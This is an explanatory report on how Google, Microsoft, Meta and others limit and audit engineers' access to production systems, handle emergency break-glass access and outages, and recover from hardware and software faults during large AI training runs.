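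Suppose a model server crashes only when a prompt contains an unusual mixture of two alphabets. An engineer with a core dump might find the prompt within minutes. Without one, the engineer may know only which part of the program failed and roughly how long the prompt was. The team would then have to generate test prompts until one caused the same crash. To collect another measurement from production, they would have to change the program, get the change reviewed and release a new version. None of the companies has published figures on how much longer repairs take under these conditions.

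### Why finished models suit this design

A finished model's weights and the program that runs it do not change between releases, so engineers can test the two together before release and put the measurements of both on the approved list. Engineers often intervene while a model is still in training, but they have little reason to edit anything on a machine running a finished model. They can also predict most of what they will need to know, such as how long responses take, how many requests fail and how much capacity is free.

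The machines are largely interchangeable too. If a service has 1,000 of them and ten fail, it loses 1% of its capacity, and other machines can take over the work. A request that was in progress can usually start again, because the failed machine held nothing that the service needs to recover. When a response takes seconds, restarting it loses little work.

AI services are becoming harder to restart without losing work. Bedrock now accepts long-running requests that continue in the background. A revised contents list for Apple's security guide, recorded by the document tracker ConductAtlas, includes an agent that uses tools over a persistent connection and keeps limited information between requests. Restarting an agent after an hour of work loses more than restarting a short answer, and the agent may repeat actions it has already taken through other services. An operator could avoid this by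 saving the agent's progress outside the machine, but that copy would contain the user's data and need the same protection.

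## Emergency access and the exceptions that remained

Apple and Google can rule out break-glass access to the machines behind their private AI services partly because those machines are interchangeable. A company's network and login system can't be swapped out in the same way, so if either fails everywhere, engineers have to repair it, and they may need the broken system to reach their repair tools.

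### How the normal routes fail together

Barrett and colleagues consider a bad update that makes the authorization system, which decides who may do what, wrongly refuse requests on a large scale. Engineers may know how to undo the update, but the same system has to authorize them to do it, so they need a way to bypass it.

A safe proxy and an approval service can also go down together if they rely on the same thing. Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose that each is down 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for

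0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

If both also need the same login system, and that system is down 0.01% of the time, its outages alone disable both for about 53 minutes a year, or 100 times as long. Making the proxy more reliable would hardly change this. Beekley and Bird mention such correlated outages as a reason to keep a break-glass route, so that Google doesn't "lock the keys in the car".

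### A fallback for each failure

Czapiński and Wolafka planned a different response for each part of the system that might fail:

| What has failed | What the engineer can do | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| The approval service | Contact its SREs, or ask to run the operation alone and give a reason, which should probably alert the security team | A colleague's judgment before the change |
| Something the proxy depends on | Contact its SREs, use its own break-glass route, or have the proxy's SREs turn on an emergency mode, for example one that stores audit logs locally | Depends on what failed; with local logs, a copy of the record outside the proxy |
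| The proxy | Request temporary membership in the groups that control the service | The proxy's limits on commands and its log of each one |

The engineer gets only as much extra access as the failure requires. When the approval service is down, the proxy can still check and log the command. The engineer gets back direct access, which Zero Touch Prod removed, only when the proxy itself is down, and only for a limited time.

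At Google, the last fallback is to request temporary membership, but that request normally needs a colleague's approval too. If the proxy and the approval service both fail, engineers may need another way in.

### When an engineer may break the glass

Beekley and Bird's team allows break-glass access only if all four of these conditions hold:

- An incident requires an immediate change to production.
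- The tools don't support the change or are unavailable.
- The system for getting a colleague's approval is unavailable.
- The engineer is someone who should have access to the thing that needs changing.

Under these conditions, an engineer must get a colleague's approval even during an outage, as long as the approval system works. Beekley said approval takes about a minute. The last condition means that people can get access by a different route in an emergency, but only if they are already entitled to it.

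If the approval system is down, however, no colleague confirms in advance that the conditions hold, so the team relies on review afterward. Google logs each use of emergency access, and a group that works across its products asks the engineers every time whether they had a good reason.

Emergency access can still require a second person's approval. Barrett and colleagues point out that approval for a broad role can serve as break-glass access when someone needs to do something very unusual. This route is available only while the approval system is working.

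### Restricting, reviewing and practicing

Barrett and colleagues recommend that, in general, only the SREs responsible for a service's reliability should have emergency ("break-glass") access. Google normally follows zero trust networking, under which a computer gains no privileges from being on the company's network. If the system that checks people and devices has failed, Barrett and colleagues rely on location instead and accept emergency connections only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security. They acknowledge the irony of trusting a location in a zero trust design. An intruder working over the internet would have to get into one of these rooms, but engineers who are at home when an outage starts would also have to travel to one before they could use emergency access.

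Break-glass access often bypasses some or all safety checks, so a mistyped command can do more damage than usual. Engineers are also likely to be in a hurry when they use it. Barrett and colleagues therefore want companies to monitor every use closely and review it soon afterward.

Google typically leaves these reviews to the engineer's own team, which might go through the past week's cases at a regular meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice if someone keeps using the emergency route to reach a resource the job doesn't require. A central team looks for outside intruders, who may do only one or two odd things in each part of the company, too few for any single team to notice the pattern.

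Barrett and colleagues warn that without this attention, break-glass access can become routine. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest measuring how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. A high count could mean that engineers are careless, but it could also mean that the normal route is too slow or can't do what they need.

Better error messages can remove some of the temptation. An engineer who gets an unexplained refusal during an incident can't tell whether the system is broken or working as intended. Barrett and colleagues suggest issuing a token with the refusal. The engineer can use it to request temporary access or give it to the security policy team to diagnose the problem. For more privileged staff, the system can also explain how to fix the problem, for example by joining a certain group. People with little or no access should get only a refusal, because an explanation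 could help an attacker work out the policy.

Beekley and Bird's team also practices breaking the glass regularly, because people easily get bad at a process they rarely use. Drills also test the mechanism itself and may reveal problems such as a credential that expired months earlier. But they add harmless entries to a log that should be nearly empty. If teams don't label the drill entries clearly, reviewers may get used to dismissing entries and miss one that needs investigation.

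### The access that Google kept

Some human access remained besides break-glass access. Google described several kinds of human access in its document on production services, whose contents date from June 2024, and some of these may have been reduced since then.

At Google, the few low-level infrastructure teams that still use a shell need a business reason and another person's approval to open one, and Google records a full transcript of the session. They keep this access for the most complex faults, where Google considers safe proxies impractical. An engineer tracing an operating system fault might run dozens of commands, choosing each one based on the last one's output. Waiting for approval of each command would be very slow, so the approval covers the whole session.

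Google also lets people open a shell without anyone's approval if it has locked itself out of its systems. It generates the SSH keys for this in a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Because the keys are offline, an intruder on Google's network can't copy them, and they still work when the online login and approval systems are down. Google logs a complete transcript of these sessions too. It doesn't disclose how many people can get to the keys or whether retrieving one takes more than one person, so outsiders can't judge how hard the exception would be to abuse.

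Development teams still have shell access to the machines where they test new hardware and low-level software. These machines don't run production services, so a mistake there shouldn't affect users. Shell access is also more useful there because the higher-level tools may not yet work on a new kind of machine.

The last group consists of production services that haven't adopted the strictest controls. Google has applied them to its most security-critical services, such as identity management, to customer products such as Filestore and Cloud SQL, and to internal systems such as Borg and the Spanner database. It says the unique requirements of individual services have delayed adoption elsewhere. It also cautions that removing all access may not be viable, because SREs need to maintain their services. Google doesn't say how many services still have weaker controls, so the extent of this exception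 is the hardest to estimate.

Technicians also still handle the machines in person, because hardware needs regular maintenance. Google requires them to have a valid business reason and hardens the machines so that physical access doesn't easily give them access to the software.

### Google's outage of June 2019

On Sunday, June 2, 2019, an outage forced Google's engineers to use their emergency plans. Google Cloud (2019) traced the outage to a maintenance event that began in one location at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time. Google's automation normally moves or stops jobs on machines that are about to undergo maintenance, but a bug let it stop jobs in several other locations too. Because of two configuration errors, the stopped jobs included the network control plane, the software that manages Google's network. The network kept running without it for a few minutes, as Google had designed it to. Then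 some locations withdrew their routes, and the remaining links became congested.

An alert reached the engineers within two minutes, but their debugging tools competed with all other traffic on the congested network. Some engineers traveled to secure facilities designed to withstand catastrophic failures. Google also lowered the priority of less critical traffic to free up capacity. Google had planned these measures as backups, but said that using them made debugging take longer.

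The disruption lasted between 3 hours 19 minutes and 4 hours 25 minutes, depending on the region. Engineers had found the cause and stopped the automation by 1:01 p.m., 76 minutes after the start, but full service did not return until 4:10 p.m. The loss of tools therefore accounts for only part of the delay. Stopping the control plane had also destroyed its configuration data, which engineers had to rebuild and could not start sending out again until 2:03 p.m.

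Google promised to make its emergency tools robust to this kind of network failure and to include such failures in its disaster tests. It also planned to store the control plane's configuration in each location, which it expected to make recovery about ten times faster.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook (now Meta) also lost its backup connection. According to Facebook (2021), engineers were doing routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that links its data centers, when a command meant to assess available capacity disconnected the entire backbone. A bug kept the tool that audits such commands from stopping this one.

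The failure then spread to DNS, the address system that was also at fault in AWS's outage of October 2025. Facebook's DNS servers stop advertising their location to the internet if they can't reach a data center, since this usually means their own connection is bad. When the backbone went down, they all stopped advertising, so the internet couldn't find them even though they were still running.

Engineers could not connect through the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate connection for managing equipment when the main one fails. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook sent people to the data centers, but its own security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. Communications of the ACM cited news reports that engineers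 could not get into the buildings, while Facebook acknowledged only that access took extra time.

After restoring the backbone, Facebook brought its services back gradually. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Years of "storm" drills helped with the recovery. In these drills, Facebook takes a data center or a whole region offline, though it had never run one that took the backbone offline.

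Facebook didn't state how long the outage lasted, but TechCentral's *Facebook down for six hours* (2021) put it at nearly six hours. Facebook said in its first statement that there was no malicious activity, so its defenses had delayed only its own staff. Santosh Janardhan, its vice president of infrastructure, still thought better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. He may well be right, but Facebook hasn't published how much of the outage it spent getting people into the buildings, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the defenses delayed recovery.

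### Permission without a connection

The engineers in both outages mainly lacked a working connection, so wider permissions on the servers would have done little to help them. Google's offline keys have the same limit, because a key is useless until its holder can connect to the machine. An emergency plan therefore also needs a route to the equipment that doesn't fail along with the main network. Facebook seemed to have such a route in its out-of-band network, but didn't explain in its account why that network failed too. A drill that disconnected the backbone might have exposed the problem.

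A good connection doesn't guarantee a fast recovery either. On July 23, 2026, traffic could not enter or leave Microsoft's West US cloud region for about five hours. Cooter (2026), in *Microsoft’s Californian outage*, reported that before routine maintenance, Microsoft had checked that at least one of two redundant paths was working. Its automation then isolated more devices than the check had covered. Engineers identified the fault within the first hour, and Cooter mentions no trouble with their tools, but restoring all the connections took about four more hours.

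### How often Microsoft's engineers work on live servers

Google describes emergency access to its most sensitive roles as very rare. Axel Rietschin, a former Microsoft engineer, describes Azure very differently in *How Microsoft Vaporized a Trillion Dollars*, a series of highly critical posts he published in 2026. He joined Azure's core engineering group in May 2023, on a team that develops hardware for its servers.

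In *How Microsoft Vaporized a Trillion Dollars, Pt. 3*, Rietschin claims that manual repairs and direct access to nodes, the servers that run customers' virtual machines, are "common daily practices". He contrasts this with a 2009 statement to ZDNET by Dave Cutler, a well-known operating-system designer who worked on Azure at the start, that Azure's control software would install, update and patch nodes without operator intervention. Rietschin believes that Microsoft released Azure about a year later, before it was ready, and has relied on people to repair it ever since. *How Microsoft Vaporized a Trillion Dollars, Pt. 5* alleges that Microsoft formally accepted manual repairs on live systems so that it could sell the service sooner.

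Rietschin's examples are clearer evidence of unreliable software than of manual access. After 11 months of development, one feature caused two serious incidents within hours of its release, and reversing it took a weekend and half of the following week. In early 2024, running a script to delete leftover files across the servers took three months. Rietschin blames the delay on the limits of Microsoft's automated systems, which suggests that engineers could not simply log in to every server and delete the files themselves.

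Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that Microsoft breaks its own rules. Zero standing access, which Microsoft promises for Microsoft 365, and the just-in-time system on Azure both control how engineers get privileges but don't limit how often they may request them. An engineer who requested a new grant every morning and spent the day repairing servers by hand would comply with both. But frequent requests would make careless approvals more likely, and each repair is another chance to make a mistake.

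The claim about daily practice rests on the account of one person, who left with grievances about how managers had handled warnings. Microsoft doesn't appear to have answered it publicly. Part of the claim has some support from ProPublica, which found that one contractor's digital escorts handled hundreds of sessions a month on the government cloud. That count doesn't measure how often engineers work on the much larger commercial service. Rietschin also took questions on the forum Hacker News as axelriet (2026), in *Decisions that eroded trust in Azure*. Some readers there described their own problems with Azure, such as connections between virtual machines that hung for no clear reason, but these readers were customers and could not see how Microsoft's staff repair servers.

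In the abstract of a talk at an @Scale conference, Microsoft describes how its engineers use SSH to debug its worldwide fleet of Kubernetes clusters. Kubernetes is an open-source system that, like Borg, runs programs across many machines. Microsoft combines SSH with just-in-time privileges and "Task-Based Execution", which presumably ties a session to a particular job, and describes the result as secure and auditable. It also uses the same components to bring AI into on-call work.

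A company that builds such a system for its whole fleet probably expects engineers to use it fairly often. But the abstract doesn't give the number of sessions, and the clusters may not include the servers Rietschin wrote about. A count of just-in-time grants on Azure's nodes would test the claim directly, but Microsoft hasn't published one.

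## What adoption cost and what it gained

Google publishes few figures on how its engineers use their access. Its main figure for the benefit of Zero Touch Prod (ZTP) is an estimate that ZTP could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of outages.

### How Google arrived at 13%

Czapiński and Wolafka outlined the method in their 2019 talk. Google set criteria for which outages were in scope for ZTP, applied them to a sample of postmortems (the reports engineers write after incidents), and extrapolated the findings to all its postmortems. A company that knows what an average outage costs can then estimate the savings in money. Czapiński and Wolafka said that Google's savings were "significantly higher" than its investment in ZTP, but they gave neither amount.

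The published versions word the 13% figure differently. Czapiński and Wolafka's slide gives it as 13% of all outages "in scope", while Google's 2020 book gives it as 13% of "all Google-evaluated outages". The slide is ambiguous. It may mean that 13% of all outages were in scope and that ZTP could have prevented or mitigated those, which would match the book. It may instead mean 13% of only the outages that were in scope. If half of all outages were in scope, that would be 6.5% of the total.

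Google was evaluating its own project and hasn't published the criteria, the sample size or the postmortems, so nobody outside the company can repeat the exercise. Sampling error is probably a minor problem, since a random sample of 200 postmortems, for instance, would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The reviewers' judgment matters more. Someone who already knows that an engineer mistyped a cluster's name can easily imagine a check that would have caught it, but an engineer would have had to think of that check before the outage.

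Counting "mitigated" outages together with "prevented" ones makes the benefit look larger. An outage that ZTP would have shortened from an hour to 50 minutes might count as much as one it would have prevented. Czapiński and Wolafka also don't mention subtracting the outages that ZTP could cause, for example when a proxy fails or automation spreads an error. But the estimate covers only outages, so it leaves out whatever Google gained by making it harder for a malicious employee or an intruder to reach users' data, which is half the purpose of the rule.

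### A break-even example

A hypothetical example shows how much these ambiguities matter. Suppose a company has 200 outages a year, at an average cost of $250,000 each. Twenty engineers spend two years building the tools, and six maintain them afterward. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, the tools cost $12 million to build and $1.8 million a year to maintain.

If ZTP prevents 13% of all outages, the company avoids 26 a year and saves $6.5 million. Less favorable readings of the 13% save much less:

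| Assumption | Saved each year | Left after maintenance | Time to recover the $12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTP prevents 13% of all outages | $6.5 million | $4.7 million | 2.6 years |
| ZTP prevents half of that 13% and halves the cost of the rest | $4.9 million | $3.1 million | 3.9 years |
| The same, but the 13% applies to only half of all outages | $2.4 million | $0.6 million | 19 years |

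The company's size matters even more. With 20 outages a year instead of 200, it would save at most $650,000, which would not pay for three of the six people who maintain the tools. It could use simpler tools, but a proxy that protects ten services costs more than a hundredth as much to build as one that protects a thousand. Google can spread that cost over many more services, so its favorable result is weak evidence that a smaller company would break even.

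### One team's first year

The other public result comes from a single team, Beekley and Bird's security and privacy group, which began enforcing its order of preference for production changes at the start of 2022. In their talk later that year, Beekley reported that manual production access had fallen by half compared with 2021.

Beekley used "manual access" to mean only the third method on the team's list, in which an engineer asks a colleague to approve a specific command. The figure therefore excludes emergency access and changes that people made with guided tools. Beekley and Bird gave no underlying counts, so the drop could be from 400 commands to 200 or from eight to four. The year was also not over, and Beekley didn't explain how the team had adjusted for that.

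The team had no comparison group either. Engineers there mostly use approved commands during incidents, so a year with fewer incidents would reduce the count even without a new policy. The result also measures access rather than harm. Beekley and Bird didn't report whether the team had fewer outages or took longer to fix them.

Nobody on the team held standing unilateral access to production. This is more informative than the halving because it shows that a team responsible for important services can work without such access, at least at a company that has already built the tools. Other teams might find the change harder, since a security team may be unusually willing to accept the inconvenience.

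Beekley and Bird were still working on two problems. The tools did not cover every change, so people still had to do some of the work. The tools also broke, and each failure pushes an engineer toward a method with more access. A team that wants less manual access therefore has to keep working on the reliability of its tools after building them.

### How Google moved away from SSH

Google describes moving its engineers away from SSH through a series of milestones that first reduced the risk of SSH and then its use.

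The first milestone was HIBA (host identity-based monitoring authorization), Google's central system for controlling and logging SSH connections. The target machine and a central proxy in BeyondCorp, Google's zero trust system, both recorded each attempt. An intruder who took over the machine and erased its log would still have left a record at the proxy.

The next milestone was to end unilateral access, and most staff lost their shells altogether.

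Narrow APIs and safe proxies took over the work people had done through SSH. Google built the narrow APIs on its existing system for communication between programs, whose security and auditing features it had been improving for decades. A company without such a system would have to build or buy one first.

Google doesn't give dates for the milestones or say how many people lost access at each. Some teams presumably got the replacements before they lost SSH, since they could not have done their jobs otherwise. Starting with logs also helps in choosing which APIs to build first, because logs record which commands people run most often.

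Google says safe proxies have since largely eliminated the need for temporary membership of production roles.

### Measuring adoption

Czapiński and Wolafka recommended that a company track its progress with many small measures, such as the number of people in production groups and the number of changes that safety checks block. The company combines these measures into a "ZTP level" for each service and displays the levels on dashboards so managers can see which services have fallen behind. Czapiński and Wolafka didn't publish Google's levels or the thresholds between them.

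Rami McCarthy, the security specialist who gave the 2024 talk *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, proposed a similar set of measures for other companies. Most of these measures can mislead if a company looks at them in isolation:

| Measure | Proposed by | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in production groups | Czapiński and Wolafka | How many accounts could do serious damage at any time | It can fall while people request temporary access more often |
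| Changes refused by safety checks | Czapiński and Wolafka | How many mistakes the checks stopped | It also rises if the checks are too strict |
| Hours of active shell access | McCarthy | How long an intruder could exploit an open privilege | It ignores what people do in those hours |
| Average time to approve a request | McCarthy | How long engineers wait | It falls if approvers stop reading requests |
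| Incidents caused by human action | McCarthy | Whether people are making fewer damaging mistakes | Incidents caused by automation may replace them |

McCarthy also listed "guardrail" measures for checking whether the new controls are doing harm. The main one is the average time to repair a service after an incident. If that rises as shell access falls, the company may have taken away something engineers needed. The others are the frequency of break-glass access, the share of temporary access requests that approvers refuse, and engineers' satisfaction with the system.

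A single level per service is convenient for managers but can hide such trade-offs. A team could improve its service's level by removing people from production groups, even if its engineers then took twice as long to fix the service. Publishing the guardrail measures next to the level would make this visible.

### What the controls cost

Barrett and colleagues write that ZTP requires extensive automation, new safe APIs and a resilient approval system. The work continues after a team has built these. On Beekley and Bird's team, a change becomes a feature request if the tools can't make it, and a bug report if automation should have made it but didn't. Both compete with the team's other work.

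Access policies also need upkeep. Barrett and colleagues say a company should always be able to find out what a given person can reach and who can reach a given service. That becomes difficult as rules multiply, so the company needs more tools to write, test and analyze them. The language for writing the rules is also hard to design. If it is too simple, developers put the missing rules into their own programs, and if it is too general, people struggle to work out what a policy allows.

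Google limits the work of adoption with a shared library that handles authorization for many services. One change to the library can let every service that uses it require a second person's approval. Engineers can then turn on the requirement for particular actions by editing a configuration file. But developers still need help from security engineers and SREs to decide which actions should need approval. If they use another company's software, they may also have to wrap it in a layer that enforces the policy.

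Another expense is a separate test environment with its own credentials, which engineers need so that a faulty test can't damage production. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a good one "isn't cheap", but warn that without it people will test in production and bypass the controls.

Approval takes time from both the engineer who waits and the colleague who reads the request. Beekley's estimate of about a minute seems plausible for a colleague who is already working on the same incident. Approval would take longer if the engineer had to wake someone, and the estimate doesn't include the time the colleague needs to return to other work. The total time also depends on how many actions require approval, so Barrett and colleagues advise classifying data and actions by risk and applying strict controls only where they matter. They want engineers to keep broad access to source code, for example,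 because people learn from reading it and fix bugs outside their own jobs.

Adoption can leave machines idle or less efficiently used. Beekley and Bird's pipeline for new machines delays their first jobs by several days. If a machine then serves for five years, a five-day delay wastes only about 0.3% of its life. The delay would matter more if a service urgently needed the capacity. Google also gives up some efficiency by running work with different security requirements on separate groups of machines.

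Building a tool to automate a task isn't always worthwhile. Google automates most credential rotation, the periodic replacement of old keys and passwords with new ones. But Beekley and Bird's team has a few credentials that span several teams and infrastructure it doesn't own. None of Google's ready-made tools can rotate these, so an engineer does it by running specific commands, each with a colleague's approval.

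A tool that took two 40-hour weeks to build and saved about two hours a year would take 40 years to recover the time spent building it, even without maintenance. The approved commands already provide much of the safety that automation would add. The team has kept the request in its backlog, behind more useful work.

### Microsoft's 34,000 engineers

Microsoft has published a much larger figure for its Secure Future Initiative, a companywide security program. In April 2025, it said it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to the initiative, or about 31,000 engineer-years. In November, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) gave the equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers, while *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025), a Microsoft post from the same day, still gave 34,000. Microsoft didn't explain in either post how it had counted them.

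Restricting staff's access to production is one part of the program. Its 28 objectives also include protecting cryptographic keys, keeping security logs for two years, fixing vulnerabilities faster and improving how Microsoft informs customers about incidents. Microsoft doesn't break down the engineers' time by objective, so the figure doesn't show how much of it went to zero standing access.

Kannan (2025) reports in *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* that more than 200 engineers removed over 1,000 cases in which one Microsoft 365 application could reach customers' content in another without proving that it was acting for a particular user. An intruder who took over such an application could have impersonated anyone. The engineers reviewed how the applications interact, retired old login methods and redesigned some systems. For instance, an application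 that needs to read certain SharePoint sites now gets permission for only those sites instead of all of them.

This work restricted programs rather than people, and Kannan doesn't say how long it took or how much engineering time it required. It shows that a company can't limit the damage from stolen access by restricting its staff alone, because a program with broad permissions is just as useful to an intruder as an engineer's account.

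Microsoft's progress reports describe some changes to how its staff reach production. The *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) stated that the company had finished rolling out its requirement for phishing-resistant credentials in production. Engineers can't be tricked into typing these into a false website, as they can a password. By November 2025, Microsoft required a locked-down device for all access to production. It was moving its higher-risk users to locked-down virtual desktops, which run in Microsoft's cloud instead of on the user's own computer. It had also reduced standing administrator access to the systems that hold its source code, and administrators there had to request temporary privileges. A wider effort to reduce high privileges, mainly those of applications, was 78% complete.

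Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) reported phishing-resistant logins for 99.97% of user-device pairs. The previous figures were 92% of employees' everyday work accounts in April 2025 and 99.6% of employees and devices that November. Coverage probably improved, but Microsoft measured slightly different things each time. It had also shut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, which keeps outsiders away but doesn't limit what its own staff can do.

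Progress on the whole program has been slower than these percentages suggest. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed five of the 28 objectives as close to completion and 12 as having made significant progress. Eight months later, its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three that had reached their target, three close to completion and 12 with significant progress.

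These numbers all measure how widely Microsoft has applied its controls. To judge what the controls achieved, an outsider would also need to know how often staff still use privileged access, how many outages their commands cause and how far intruders get. A phishing-resistant login makes it much harder to steal an account, but it doesn't stop an authorized engineer from typing the wrong command.

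### How smaller companies get there

Few companies can afford an effort on this scale. McCarthy, who had helped build the infrastructure security program at the design-software company Figma, described a more gradual path in five stages. The headcounts are rough guides to when a company should have reached or left a stage:

| Stage | Who can reach production | Number of engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Everyone has administrator rights and a shell, often over the open internet | Up to 10 or 20, outside sensitive industries |
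| Foundational | Broad roles such as reader, engineer and administrator, with shells still widely available | By about 50 |
| Established | Narrower roles for each team, with some temporary access | By about 500 |
| Advanced | Internal tools handle common tasks, and shells are disappearing | None given |
| Zero Touch Production | Changes follow Google's three routes | None given |

McCarthy's slides give no data for the headcounts, which seem to come from experience. They do suggest that a company can reasonably operate for years without ZTP. A hospital or bank would presumably need to adopt it sooner than a game company of the same size.

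Delay makes standing access harder to remove, however. McCarthy warns that people and systems come to depend on any privilege that is always available. A script written in a company's first year may still need administrator rights when the company has 400 engineers, and someone must find and replace it before anybody can remove those rights.

To move from one stage to the next, McCarthy recommends six steps:

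1. Measure how people use their access.
2. Make shell access safer.
3. Build alternatives to the shell and split broad roles into narrower ones.
4. Reduce standing access.
5. Make the alternatives easier to use.
6. Make risky access less convenient.

This is close to the order Google followed with SSH. A small company can buy or rent many of the parts that Google had to build. McCarthy suggests that a company with servers on AWS switch from ordinary SSH to Session Manager by the established stage. AWS charges nothing extra for Session Manager, which lets engineers open a shell without exposing the server to the internet and ties access to the company's existing AWS permissions. However, engineers have to get used to it, and the company must maintain a small program on each server.

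McCarthy claims that engineers who access production don't need an interactive session 95% of the time. His slides include no source for that figure, but the idea is plausible, since many people open a shell just to run a script or look something up. He lists six replacements that together let a company stop using the shell: a way to run scripts, background jobs, a set of internal tools, a controlled workspace, read-only access to data for analysis, and break-glass access. For example, an analyst who logs in to a production database to count new customers could query a copy of the data instead.

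Temporary access makes the transition easier because the company doesn't have to remove shell access all at once. It can gradually make the shell harder to use, first by asking for a reason, then by requiring approval, and later by shortening how long access lasts.

McCarthy also recommends a single command-line program as the entry point to all production access. It can choose the right role for the engineer, show why a request failed and collect the measurements from the first step. The company can later replace the systems behind it without making everyone learn new commands.

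McCarthy thinks companies should aim for zero touch production, but he cautions that it is "rarely your highest ROI for security". For instance, a company with 30 engineers whose servers accept SSH connections from anywhere on the internet would almost certainly gain more by restricting that access than by building a safe proxy.

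## What people change during a training run

A large AI training run is a single computation, unlike most of the services described so far, which run as many separate copies. It can use thousands of accelerators (chips such as GPUs, built for the arithmetic that training requires) for weeks. It produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.

### One job across thousands of chips

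A run repeats one short cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. For a language model, a step works roughly like this:

1. The system divides a batch of text among groups of accelerators that are all training the same model.
2. Each group predicts the next piece of text at every position. The average error of these predictions is the loss, which should fall as the run goes on.
3. Each group calculates how a small change in every weight would affect the loss. The result is the gradient.
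4. The groups combine their gradients and all make the same update to the weights.

No group can start the next step until all the groups have combined their gradients, so one dead chip normally stops the whole run and one slow chip delays it. The system regularly saves a copy of the run's state, called a checkpoint. After a fault, it replaces the broken machine, loads the latest checkpoint on every machine and repeats the steps since that checkpoint.

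The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs that had to recover 103 times. Each checkpoint was 7.7 terabytes. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach its first step, and the run then took another 34 minutes to regain 90% of its normal speed. Reflection estimates that a typical restart loses about an hour.

Larger runs fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a run of that size at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes. If restarting takes 10 of those minutes, the share left for training is

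8 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.44, or about 44%.

People and software intervene in a run for three kinds of reason:

| Intervention | Example | What someone must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware recovery | Replace a server with a faulty GPU and restart | Which machine is faulty |
| Software repair | Fix a program that crashes when a login credential expires | Which code is wrong and what should replace it |
| Research change | Make smaller updates to the weights after the loss jumps | What will produce a better model |

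It isn't always obvious which of these changes a run needs. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, examined a month of incidents on the company's larger jobs. In 62 of them, a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. Engineers' code caused 41 of these incidents, and the infrastructure caused the other 21.

### Replacing hardware

In 2022, recovering from hardware failures was still partly manual. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a model with 175 billion weights on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspicious ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 servers, and from that number they estimated that the run had also restarted automatically more than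 70 times.

Two years later, Meta reported far less manual work on a much larger run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only three required significant manual intervention. Meta doesn't define "significant", so the figure may leave out small jobs such as confirming that a server was broken.

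ByteDance's ByteRobust system checks GPUs every 10 seconds and network equipment every 30. When a check clearly identifies a broken machine, ByteRobust automatically stops the job, removes the machine and brings in a spare that has already passed testing. A job on 1,024 machines keeps four spares, which ByteDance expects to be enough in 99% of cases, based on past failure rates.

If the cause of a failure is unclear, ByteRobust runs further tests and then retries the job, in case the fault was temporary. If the job still fails, ByteRobust goes back to an earlier version of the code. As a last resort, it searches for a machine that makes wrong calculations without reporting an error, a fault known as silent data corruption.

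Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, has this fault. ByteRobust divides the machines into six groups of four neighbors, and each group repeats a smaller version of the training job. The group with machines 12 to 15 fails. ByteRobust then forms six new groups by taking every sixth machine, and this time the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 was in both failing groups, so ByteRobust removes it. The method depends on the fault appearing in both rounds, and an intermittent fault may not. Across 19 large jobs, 1.23% of failures needed this search.

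ByteRobust often wastes some capacity to save time. When a job hangs, it may remove a whole group of eight machines even though only one or two are faulty. This wastes less GPU time than keeping thousands of other GPUs waiting while it looks for the faulty ones.

Google avoids many full restarts. Its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes a run across several data centers where hardware problems interrupted training several times an hour. When part of the system fails, the rest reorganizes and continues at about 97% of full speed. This loses tens of seconds instead of the 10 minutes or more that Google would otherwise spend waiting for healthy machines. Meta's method for 100,000 GPUs similarly lets healthy groups continue while the failed one restarts. With it, Salpekar and colleagues raise the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%.

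Silent data corruption is harder to handle automatically because the run may continue with damaged weights. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Meta's automation handled most hardware faults well, but 37 of the 678 interruptions involved corruption or impossible numerical results. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the only visible damage was to 32 of the model's two trillion weights.

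When a training step produces suspicious measurements, Google's system immediately repeats it and compares the results from each chip. Google repeated about 0.25% of steps for this reason, and 6% of the repeats revealed real corruption, or about 15 corrupted steps in every 100,000. Google says it now identifies most of the faulty chips within minutes, a task that could take many hours in earlier runs.

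### Fixing software

Restarting a run on healthy machines doesn't fix broken software. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes automatic recovery less favorably than reports from the largest companies do. Lablup, which makes GPU management software, analyzed 73 days of training on a 504-GPU cluster in South Korea. The system could retry a failed job about every 10 minutes. Of 12 series of retries, only four got training going again.

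Lablup compares this 33% success rate with 12.5% for jobs that people started by hand, but a series gets several chances and a manual start gets one. The 12 series contained 61 automatic retries. If each successful series needed only one retry to work, the success rate per retry was

4 ÷ 61 ≈ 0.07, or about 7%.

Automatic retries still had an advantage at night and on weekends, when engineers could take many hours to respond.

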